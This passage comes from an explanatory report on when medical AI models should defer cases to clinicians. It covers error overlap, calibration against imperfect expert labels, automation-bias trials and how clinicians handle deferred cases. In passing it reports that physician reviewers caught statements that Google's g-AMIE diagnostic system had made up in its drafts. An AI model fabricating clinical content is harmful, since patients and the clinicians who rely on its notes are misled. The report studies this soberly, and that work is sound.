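|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 60 | 40 | 140 | 940 |
| 20 | 80 | 180 | 980 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the model's and clinicians' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 20 cases, since 10% of 20% is 2%. Each additional shared error reduces both the gain and the loss by one case. Both average accuracies are the same in every row, so a trial that reports only averages can't show which row a hospital is in.

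The gain share cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a model that is right 98% of the time has a gain share of at most 2%. Perfect choice is also too generous a target, because it counts lucky guesses as gains. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the model's errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, the coin's gain share is 5%, and perfect choice between the two would reach 95% accuracy. No real rule could get any of that gain, because nothing about a case indicates when the coin will be right.

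### Two studies with online raters

Two recent studies measured these shares on a large scale, though neither studied clinicians. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with about 420 raters recruited online. The questions covered facts, science, long documents and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

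The humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The 19-point gap in accuracy implies that the reverse happened on about 28%. The best rule for combining their answers used the confidence of both and was 69.3% accurate. The gain was 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from chance.

Xu and colleagues also examined the questions on which the model was least confident, the ones a deferral rule would hand over. The test set had 122 such questions, of which the model got 46 right and the raters 43. The raters got 19 of the model's 76 errors right but missed 22 of the 46 questions it had answered correctly, so handing over all 122 would have resulted in three fewer right answers. A rule that compared the model's confidence with the raters' got 51 right, though this difference could again be due to chance.

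Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions related to AI safety and 416 online raters, with three raters voting on each question. The humans and the models were similarly accurate.

| Model | Gain share | Loss share | Model alone | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

The possible gain was large, but the rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's did not achieve it. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. On average, the chosen answers were 0.3 points less accurate than those of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Even that figure overstates how well the rules performed, because the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

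The confidence scores were probably too weak for choosing between the model and the human raters. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement among the human raters had an AUROC of only 0.64. A rule that compares two such scores will often choose the one who is wrong.

The content of a question might be a better guide than confidence to who should answer it. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that humans were better at noticing when an assistant manipulated a user socially, while the model was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions and had a language model decide who should answer each of their own questions. This did about one point worse than the model alone, a difference that could be due to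 chance. The patterns did not seem to carry over to new tasks, so a hospital probably couldn't borrow such instructions from another specialty.

The size of the shares depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both parties make mistakes, so they required a screening model to score below 70% and rejected several tasks that models had nearly mastered. A gain share of 12.7% is impossible on a medical task where the model is right 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly beats laypeople, which helps explain their smaller gain share. They also let raters use other AI tools, which could have led the raters to make the same mistakes as the model.

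Clinicians could do better or worse than these raters. They know far more about medicine than laypeople, so they should correct more of a medical model's errors. But they also learned from many of the textbooks and guidelines the model was trained on, so they may make more of the same errors.

### Errors from shared evidence

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, trace this kind of dependence to the information that the human and the AI share. In their framework, each draws on part of a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. If an AI improves by using more of the same pool, the overlap stays about the same, so it depends more on the medical task than on the particular model. The overlap is probably large for a radiologist and a model that read the same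 image, and smaller for a doctor at the bedside and a model trained on old records.

Overlap between a doctor's evidence and a model's is dangerous when the doctor doesn't allow for it. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a positive blood test is nine times as common in people who have it. A positive test then raises the probability to 50%. If the doctor and the model have both used the test, and she treats the model's report of 50% as new evidence, she counts the test twice and arrives at 90%.

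Amin and colleagues work out when AI advice helps people who always make this mistake. With low overlap, the advice helps until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps. With high overlap, advice never helps, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. These results don't carry over to a doctor who receives a case without the AI's output.

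Their framework also shows a limit of the gain share. In one of their examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's justifies treatment alone, but the two together do. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease, the doctor notices a sign that is 20 times as common in those patients, and the model finds an unrelated pattern of the same strength. Each finding alone puts the probability of disease at about 17%, so if treatment requires 50%, both the doctor and the model decide against it. Together the findings put the probability at about 80%, so both are wrong for four in five patients with both findings. The gain share among those four in five is zero, and no rule for choosing between the two answers would help, but the decision would change if the doctor told the model about the sign.

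### Why two calibrated parties are not enough

Making sure that the clinician and the model are each well calibrated doesn't spare a hospital from collecting data on both. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there is some situation in which the rule does worse than the less accurate of the two.

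This can happen with a deferral threshold. For example, in an invented set of 100 cases, the model answers when it is at least 70% sure, and the clinician answers the rest.

| Cases | Model | Clinician | Result with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right, 80% sure | right, 80% sure | right |
| 15 | wrong, 80% sure | right, 60% sure | wrong |
| 15 | right, 60% sure | wrong, 80% sure | wrong |
| 10 | wrong, 60% sure | wrong, 60% sure | wrong |

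The model and the clinician are both calibrated. Each is right on 60 of the 75 cases where it is 80% sure and on 15 of the 25 where it is 60% sure, so each alone is right on 75 of the 100 cases. When the model defers on the 25 cases where it is less sure, only 60 answers are right, because the clinician is wrong on all 25. Following whichever of the two is more confident also gives 60 right answers, while choosing the correct answer whenever either has it would give 90.

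This happens because calibration describes each party's answers as a whole. A calibrated clinician who is 80% sure is right 80% of the time on average, but she may be right far less often on the cases where the model disagrees with her. The theorem shows only that calibration can't rule out such cases, not that they are common.

The one exception is that a calibrated party is always safe to follow when it is completely certain, because its answer is then right whatever the other party thinks. In the theorem, "certain" means a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so 95% is not enough. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other override only obvious errors.

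In practice, combining a model's judgments with a clinician's works when their errors are independent or when it's known how their errors are related. A hospital can't assume independence, so it needs records of both judging the same cases, like those CoDoC was trained on.

### Whether physicians know something the model lacks

Physicians can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that it lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information and applied it to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood tests, pulse and other simple facts. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days or had to return to hospital after being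 sent home.

Physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

To test whether physicians' decisions added anything to the score, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts behind it. They swapped the two admission decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If physicians knew nothing useful beyond those facts, swaps would remove errors about as often as they caused them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have caused errors and only 2 would have removed them. When physicians admitted only one patient in a pair, and only one needed admission, they nearly always chose the right one.

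The physicians evidently used information outside the score. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score. A language model that read the whole record might also take blood thinners into account, so the result is weaker evidence about current models than about this score. Admission can also affect whether a patient gets a procedure, though at these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the procedure.

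In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for specific patients on whom human judgment helps. They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms reported atelectasis, the radiologists could identify some who didn't have it.

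The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not, so we can count each radiologist's gains and losses compared with accepting the algorithms' answer.

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected (gain) | Real cases missed (loss) | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that radiologists outperform every algorithm on these patients. That is true by their measure, the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for any algorithm that gives everyone the same answer. But handing these patients over would have barely changed the number of right answers with two of the radiologists, and would have lowered it with the third. Even when a radiologist said that the lung was normal, the patient had atelectasis about half the time. The radiologists had useful information,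 but not enough to justify replacing the algorithms' answers with theirs.

This study's ground truth was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, so a "corrected" false alarm means only that one radiologist agreed with most of the others. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, and they might have had more to add with access to the patient.

For language models, the closest clinical evidence comes from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a collection of health conversations graded against physician-written criteria. Physicians could improve on the answers they saw from OpenAI's September 2024 models but, on average, not on those from its April 2025 models. This fits the expectation that the gain share shrinks as models improve. It doesn't show that the gain share had reached zero, because an average of no change could also mean that physicians improved some answers and worsened others. They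 also worked on all kinds of answers, not just those the model was unsure about.

### The measurement that is missing

A direct test would use several thousand real cases in which later examinations or the course of the illness established the diagnosis. A current model would diagnose every case and give its confidence. Clinicians like those who would receive the deferred cases would diagnose the same cases, with their usual access to patients and records.

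Clinicians must answer without seeing the model's answers, because seeing them can make a test underestimate how often clinicians are right where the model is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but raters who had seen three of Sonnet's candidate answers were right on only 20.6%. It isn't clear whether raters were randomly assigned to the two groups, but a drop that large would make a test miss more than 40% of the model's errors that unaided clinicians would get right.

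The researchers would then count gains and losses separately for cases above and below the deferral threshold. They would need many cases. Suppose 1,000 cases fall below the threshold, with a gain share of 15% and a loss share of 12%. The net benefit would be 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.2, which is not quite enough to show that deferral helps. With 2,000 cases, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.3.

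The cases above the threshold also matter, although clinicians wouldn't normally see them. If clinicians correct many of the model's confident errors but few of its uncertain ones, they can improve on the model, but the confidence threshold is sending them the wrong cases. The researchers could then use half of the data to find a better rule, based on the type of case or the clinician's specialty, and test it on the other half. If the gain share were close to zero at every level of confidence, no rule for choosing between the two answers could make deferral more accurate than the model alone.

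## What clinicians do with the cases handed to them

Most estimates of the potential benefit of deferral come from simulations that reuse clinicians' past decisions, as in the tests of CoDoC. These simulations assume that a clinician who learns that the model abstained will decide as she would have without it. But the abstention is itself information, and it may affect her decision.

### "The model defers to you"

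*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). A patient can have any combination of these, and a model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each cause.

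Every clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores, while the other 134 saw a version that replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which made the selection far more accurate than any real confidence score would. It hid every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the hidden predictions were right.

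The table covers only the diagnoses for which the model's prediction was marked for hiding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decision | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but less than half of it in treatment. Clinicians also made different errors than they did with no AI. The rate of missed diagnoses rose by 18% (from 39% to 46%) and the rate of missed treatments by 35%, though only the second increase was statistically significant.

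This change barely shows in overall accuracy. Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, the rates in the table give 66 diagnostic errors with no AI (39 missed diagnoses and 27 false ones) and 67 with deferral (46 missed and 21 false). But if a missed diagnosis does three times as much harm as a false one, the weighted totals are 144 with no AI and 159 with deferral. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

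### Why they missed more

Clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no". The researchers tried to prevent this by making them confirm, before they could go on, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but clinicians could tick the right box and still not keep this in mind.

If a model uses a real threshold to decide when to defer, a clinician who reads a deferral as a "no" could be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a calibrated model defers whenever it puts the probability between 30% and 70%. At least 30% of the deferred patients then have the disease, three times the usual rate, so a deferral should make the clinician more suspicious of disease.

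Another possible explanation is that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the hidden ones. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia may think less about heart failure. This would be a problem for systems that withhold part of an answer, but not for those that hand over the whole case. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This explanation has little support, since average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

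The order of the cases could also explain some of the missed diagnoses. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or growing caution would look like an effect of AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed 44% of the conditions that were present, almost as many as those who saw the deferral message. For nearly all of these conditions, the prediction shown to the first group was a false negative. Either a deferral message leads to about as many misses as a false negative, or something about the later cases raised misses in both groups. A third group working without AI throughout would have distinguished these explanations.

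Survey order can't explain the difference in false alarms, because clinicians who saw the predictions and those who didn't were at the same stage of the survey. The study is therefore good evidence that hiding wrong predictions prevents overdiagnosis, but weaker evidence that the message itself causes missed diagnoses.

The effects may also depend on who receives the case. Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference. In a revised analysis, Jabbour and colleagues found that undertreatment rose most among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, which suggests that experience or training might reduce it.

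*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes learning to defer, which determines who decides a case, from selective disclosure, which determines only what the human sees. Jabbour and colleagues tested selective disclosure, so clinicians also decided the cases for which the model's predictions were shown. If a hospital let its model decide the confident cases alone, its clinicians would have different work and might behave differently.

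### Reviewing a finished draft

Google's g-AMIE sends every case to a physician, however confident the model is. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system questions patients by text chat without giving any diagnosis or advice specific to them. It then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads and edits both, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

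The researchers tried this in 60 scenarios with actors as patients, and other physicians rated the notes before and after editing. The edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in 4 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. If edits that changed the quality were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, so these figures are only modest evidence that review does harm. However, they are hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

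The same reviewers also edited drafts by early-career physicians and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written them. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 drafts by early-career physicians and 10 of the 60 from the other group. The reviewers had more to correct in these drafts than in g-AMIE's. According to an automated rater, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

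Some of the apparent harm may be stylistic. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and the raters may have valued those reasons. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that some edits served billing or made the text clearer for patients. In interviews, reviewers complained that they had no flexible way to contact the patient, which kept them from getting the information a physician is most likely to add. They also caught statements that the system had made up.

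Reviewing a draft took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Selective deferral could save more. If a consultation takes 15 minutes, reviewing drafts for 100 patients takes 900 minutes, while giving 20 of the patients a full consultation and leaving the rest to the model takes 300. Reviewers also found the work tiring, perhaps because the notes were so long.

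### What to send with the case

A hospital could pass on the model's suggestion along with a deferred case, but this is risky because those suggestions are the most likely to be wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the summer of 2025, they gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the rest could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

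Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

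The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats the gap between the two groups as the measure of automation bias. But wrong information might have the same effect whether it came from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook, and the trial can't rule this out because no group received the same errors from a person. It also had no group without advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues' study helps with the second problem, since performance there was 10 points lower with wrong predictions than with no AI.

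The objection doesn't matter much to a hospital deciding whether to show a doubtful suggestion, because hiding the suggestion prevents the harm either way. It matters more for training, because if doctors follow plausible errors from any source, teaching them to be suspicious of machines won't solve the problem.

The hospital could instead show the suggestion with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

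The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the traffic light. Three other language models supplied the ratings, and they may catch planted errors more easily than misconceptions they share with the model they are checking. If they rate a shared misconception green, the traffic light could make matters worse.

Strong and colleagues designed their handover, called guided deferral, so that people think first. In the pilot with spinal MRI reports, each participant answered before seeing anything from the model. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on. If it differed, the participant saw the model's best reasons for and against the diagnosis and could change or keep the answer.

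All 20 participants did better with this guidance. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply giving in to it. A hospital would want this from a handover, but a spine surgeon would have less to learn from the model's reasons than these non-specialists did. The design also couldn't correct a mistake that the participant and the model both made, because matching answers triggered no guidance.

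Clinicians may not need to answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the analysis first scored slightly higher than those who answered first. But the AI in that trial was usually right. When a model is right only about half the time, independent judgment is more valuable, and the order could matter more too.

### Fewer cases, but harder ones

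Cases that a model gets wrong also tend to be hard for clinicians. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians working without AI made the correct diagnosis 80% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 66% of the time when the prediction was marked for hiding. Nearly all of the predictions marked for hiding were wrong.

Hard cases also take longer, so deferral saves a smaller share of a clinician's time than of her cases. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 80 are routine and take 4 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 15. A clinician needs 620 minutes for all of them. If the model handles the routine cases, she still has 300 minutes of work, so she saves 52% of her time rather than 80%. A manager who cut her hours by 80% would leave her 124 minutes, or about 6 for each hard case.

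Easy cases give clinicians a rest between difficult ones. Whether clinicians would wear out if the AI handled the easy cases probably depends on how much time they have for each case.

Deferral could also relieve clinicians of the strain of repeatedly weighing a machine's advice against their own judgment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found this so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's input. In the paper's own experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on all of them or abstained on a random subset. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, but it tended to have the opposite effect on people who rated their expertise as low.

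The participants weren't clinicians, and the advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. In a hospital, a specialist who becomes more receptive will also accept more of the model's confident errors. But the result is another reason to doubt that abstention is neutral, because here it changed how people treated the cases where the AI gave advice.

### Losing practice

Clinicians who receive only hard cases might lose some of their skill, and trainees might never acquire it. In the German mammography replay, the model correctly cleared 63% of examinations by itself. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read fewer than 1,850, and few of them would be plainly normal. Trainees learn to recognize disease partly by seeing many people without it.

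The colonoscopy study, the main evidence of lost skill, doesn't settle whether clinicians lose skill when AI takes the easy cases, because the AI in that study assisted with whole examinations. Selective deferral might even protect some skills, because a clinician who gets a hard case without the model's suggestion has to work it out herself, which a doctor given advice on every case can stop doing.

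One precaution is to mix a random sample of routine cases into the clinician's queue without marking them. She would keep some practice on ordinary patients, and the hospital would get the audit it needs to find confidently wrong answers. She could also infer less from receiving a case, since not every case in the queue would have been too hard for the model. Reviewing the routine cases would take up some of the time that deferral was meant to save.

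### A trial with real deferred cases

A convincing trial would compare three groups of patients: those whose cases are decided by clinicians without a model, by the model alone, or under selective deferral. The researchers would fix the threshold beforehand and select the deferred cases using a real, error-prone confidence score instead of an answer key. Clinicians would have their usual workload and access to patients, and later tests or follow-up would establish the diagnoses.

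Researchers could measure a model's accuracy on its own without letting it treat anyone, by recording its answer for every patient and keeping those answers from the clinicians. Measuring its effect on patients' health would require letting it decide, which would be easiest to justify where a wrong decision does little harm and someone can soon reverse it.

To test the assumption behind the simulations, the researchers would randomly choose half of the deferred cases to arrive with a message that the model had abstained. The other half would look like ordinary cases. Both halves would be equally hard and spread over the same weeks, so a difference in missed diagnoses would have to come from the message. The clinicians could also work through the same test cases before the trial and a year later to show whether their skills had declined.

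To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46%, the trial would need about 780 patients with the condition in each half. If half of the deferred patients have the condition and the model defers a fifth of its cases, the deferral group alone would need about 15,600 patients, and more if each clinician's answers tend to be similar.

The most useful comparison would be between the accuracy of clinicians and the model on the same deferred cases, with and without the deferral message. If the clinicians are more accurate whether or not they see the message, the handover works. If they are more accurate only without it, the hospital should keep the deferral threshold and change the message. If the model is more accurate either way, deferring fewer cases would improve accuracy more than any improvement to the message.

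## How to calibrate a model when the reference labels come from less accurate experts

A hospital needs labelled cases to set a deferral threshold, and doctors often provide the labels. This causes problems when the model is more accurate than those doctors.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and reports 95% confidence each time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The reference labels come from an expert who is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the model's. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so they agree on 86% of cases.

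If the hospital treats the clinician's labels as the truth, the model looks overconfident by 9 percentage points. This scoring counts every disagreement as the model's error, but the model is right in about two thirds of the 14% of cases where it and the clinician disagree.

Recalibrating the model to the expert's labels would lower its confidence to 86%. With a deferral threshold of 90%, the model would then defer all 1,000 questions it used to answer. A clinician as accurate as the expert would get 900 of them right, while the model would have got 950.

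A real model is more confident in some cases than in others, so after recalibration it would usually defer only some of the cases it used to answer. But even a model that never made a mistake would agree with this expert only 90% of the time, so no recalibrated score could go above 90% except by chance, and no model could reliably pass a test for an error rate below 10%.

### Correcting for the expert's errors

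If the expert's accuracy is known, simple algebra can remove the effect of her errors. A model that is right with probability p agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.90p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.80p.

Solving for p gives

p = (agreement − 0.10) / 0.80,

and an agreement of 86% gives 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%, the model's true accuracy.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, generalize this correction by giving an expert two rates, since she may miss disease more often than she reports it falsely. She says "yes" at rate a when the true answer is no, and at rate b when it is yes. If she labels a share s of a group "yes", the true share is (s − a) / (b − a). For example, a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients has a = 0.05 and b = 0.80. If she labels half of a group as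 cancer, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%.

The correction also magnifies measurement errors. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an agreement of 86% is about 2.2 points either way, and dividing by 0.80 widens it to 2.7. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the divisor would be 0.20 and the interval would be about 15 points either way. If the hospital believes she is right 88% of the time when the true figure is 90%, the formula overestimates the model's accuracy as 97% instead of 95%.

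Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four data sets by adding simulated annotators who made errors at random. On a data set about incomes, recalibrating to the annotators' average labels raised the true calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points, while recalibrating to corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. The test favoured the method because the simulated errors were independent, as the method assumes. Even so, one version of the corrected method made calibration worse on one data set.

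They also used photographs of animals and vehicles that real people had labelled. Recalibrating to the raw labels reduced the calibration error measured against those labels from 2.8 to 0.45 points, but increased the error measured against the reference labels. A hospital that had only the raw labels would have seen only the improvement.

In medical imaging, Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, also found that label errors disturb calibration more than they disturb training, and developed a correction that uses estimated error rates. *LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that the model's score contradicts. This helps if the label is usually wrong when the two disagree. But when the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, the method gives less weight to evidence of the kind of error that deferral misses.

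### When the model and the expert make the same mistakes

The simple correction fails if the model and the expert tend to be wrong on the same cases. This is likely if the model learned from her labels, or from those of colleagues with the same training. The table holds the model's accuracy at 95% and the expert's at 90%, and varies only how many of the model's errors she also makes.

| Share of the model's errors that the expert also makes | Agreement | Accuracy according to the formula |
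|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 86% | 95% |
| 30% | 88% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 95% | 106% |

A mistaken accuracy estimate of 97.5% is harder to notice than one of 106%, because it is plausible. A hospital that believed the 97.5% estimate would let the model answer cases that the model should have deferred.

Agreement with an expert is a poor measure of a model's accuracy unless we know how often the two make the same mistakes. If a model agrees on 86% of cases with an expert who is right on 90%, the model's own accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. It is 76% if the model repeats all of her mistakes and is also wrong on the 14% of cases where they disagree, and 96% if it is right on every case she gets wrong.

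Errors can also coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the model is confident on three-quarters of cases, and the expert is right on 95% of those and 75% of the rest, so her average is still 90%. If the model is right on 80% of the cases where it is unsure, and their errors within that group are independent, the two agree on 65% of them. Using her average accuracy in the formula then gives an estimate of 69% for the model's accuracy on these cases. The hospital would hand them to the expert, believing she was better, and accuracy on them would fall from 80% to 75%.

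Using the clinician's accuracy on hard cases instead of her average would fix this, but that accuracy is difficult to measure because the labels for hard cases are also the least certain. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Poor scores on the deferred cases therefore don't show that the clinicians or the model are bad at them.

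### Several labels for each case

When several experts label each case, a hospital can estimate each expert's accuracy without knowing the correct labels. The classic method is a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. It starts by guessing the correct label for each case, usually by majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate each expert's error rates. It then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate experts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true class of each case is hidden.

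A small example shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Two experts, A and B, and the model all answer the same yes-or-no questions. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and the model on 86%, and B and the model on 77%. Double each figure and subtract one, which gives 0.48, 0.72 and 0.54. If all errors are independent, and equally common on "yes" and "no" cases, each of these numbers is the product of two individual scores, where a rater's score is twice their accuracy minus one. The square of the model's score is therefore

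0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81.

The model's score is 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for A and 80% for B. This method doesn't require knowing any true answers, but it does assume that the raters do better than guessing.

Two raters judging a single group of patients don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Their labels give three frequencies (how often each says "yes" and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: the disease's prevalence and two error rates for each rater. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters are enough if they judge two groups of patients with different prevalences, which gives six frequencies and six unknowns. Hanada and Futami form the two groups by splitting cases into those with high and low model scores. Their method assumes that the experts' error rates are the same in both groups, which may not hold if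 the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the experts.

Shared errors also distort these estimates. If expert A makes the same mistake on half of the questions the model gets wrong, A and the model agree on 90% of questions instead of 86%, and the estimated accuracies become 97% for the model, 92% for A and 78% for B. These are too high for the two raters who share mistakes and too low for the independent one. Adding more experts with the same training would not help.

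Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that across 39 data sets labelled by people, the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's model were too high and those from a simple majority vote were too low. One would expect this overconfidence if the raters shared errors, because the model would count each repeated mistake as separate evidence. Singer and colleagues improved calibration by averaging the methods and rescaling the result, but the rescaling requires some cases whose true labels are known.

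### When experts disagree because the case is unclear

The methods above assume that each case has one right answer that a good enough expert would find, but sometimes the available information isn't enough to determine the answer. Suppose 100 patients have rashes that look the same in a photograph, and 60 of them have eczema and 40 have psoriasis. A panel of dermatologists who see only the photographs may vote to label all 100 cases as eczema.

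A well-calibrated model gives eczema a probability of 60%. Its answer always matches the voted labels, so it looks underconfident. Recalibrating it to those labels would raise its confidence to 100%, and it would release all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, without deferring to a clinician. Voting has the opposite effect from the random errors in the first example, which made a good model look overconfident and defer too much.

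Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, propose labels that preserve disagreement among experts. They used skin photographs for which several dermatologists had each ranked the conditions they considered possible. In the simplest scheme, a condition gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, and its weight in the label is its share of the total points. If one dermatologist ranks eczema above psoriasis, another lists only eczema, and a third ranks psoriasis above eczema, eczema gets 2.5 points and psoriasis 1.5, so the label is 62.5% eczema and 37.5% psoriasis.

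A dermatology study found substantial uncertainty in a large part of its data, and concluded that the usual method of scoring against the top-ranked condition greatly overstated models' performance. Results also varied by several percentage points with the assumed reliability of the dermatologists, which could change which model looked best.

A label based on the share of experts who suspect a disease measures the spread of their opinions, not the probability of disease. If three dermatologists in ten suspect melanoma, the patient's chance of having it isn't necessarily 30%. All ten may have overlooked something, or the three may specialize in melanoma and be more likely to be right.

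Script concordance testing, a method from medical education, also scores answers against a range of expert opinion. Test-takers read a description of a patient, learn a new fact and rate how much more or less likely it makes a diagnosis or a treatment choice. Under the usual scoring rule, the expert panel's most common answer earns full credit and other answers earn credit in proportion to their votes. If six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "no change" and one chooses "somewhat less likely", these answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

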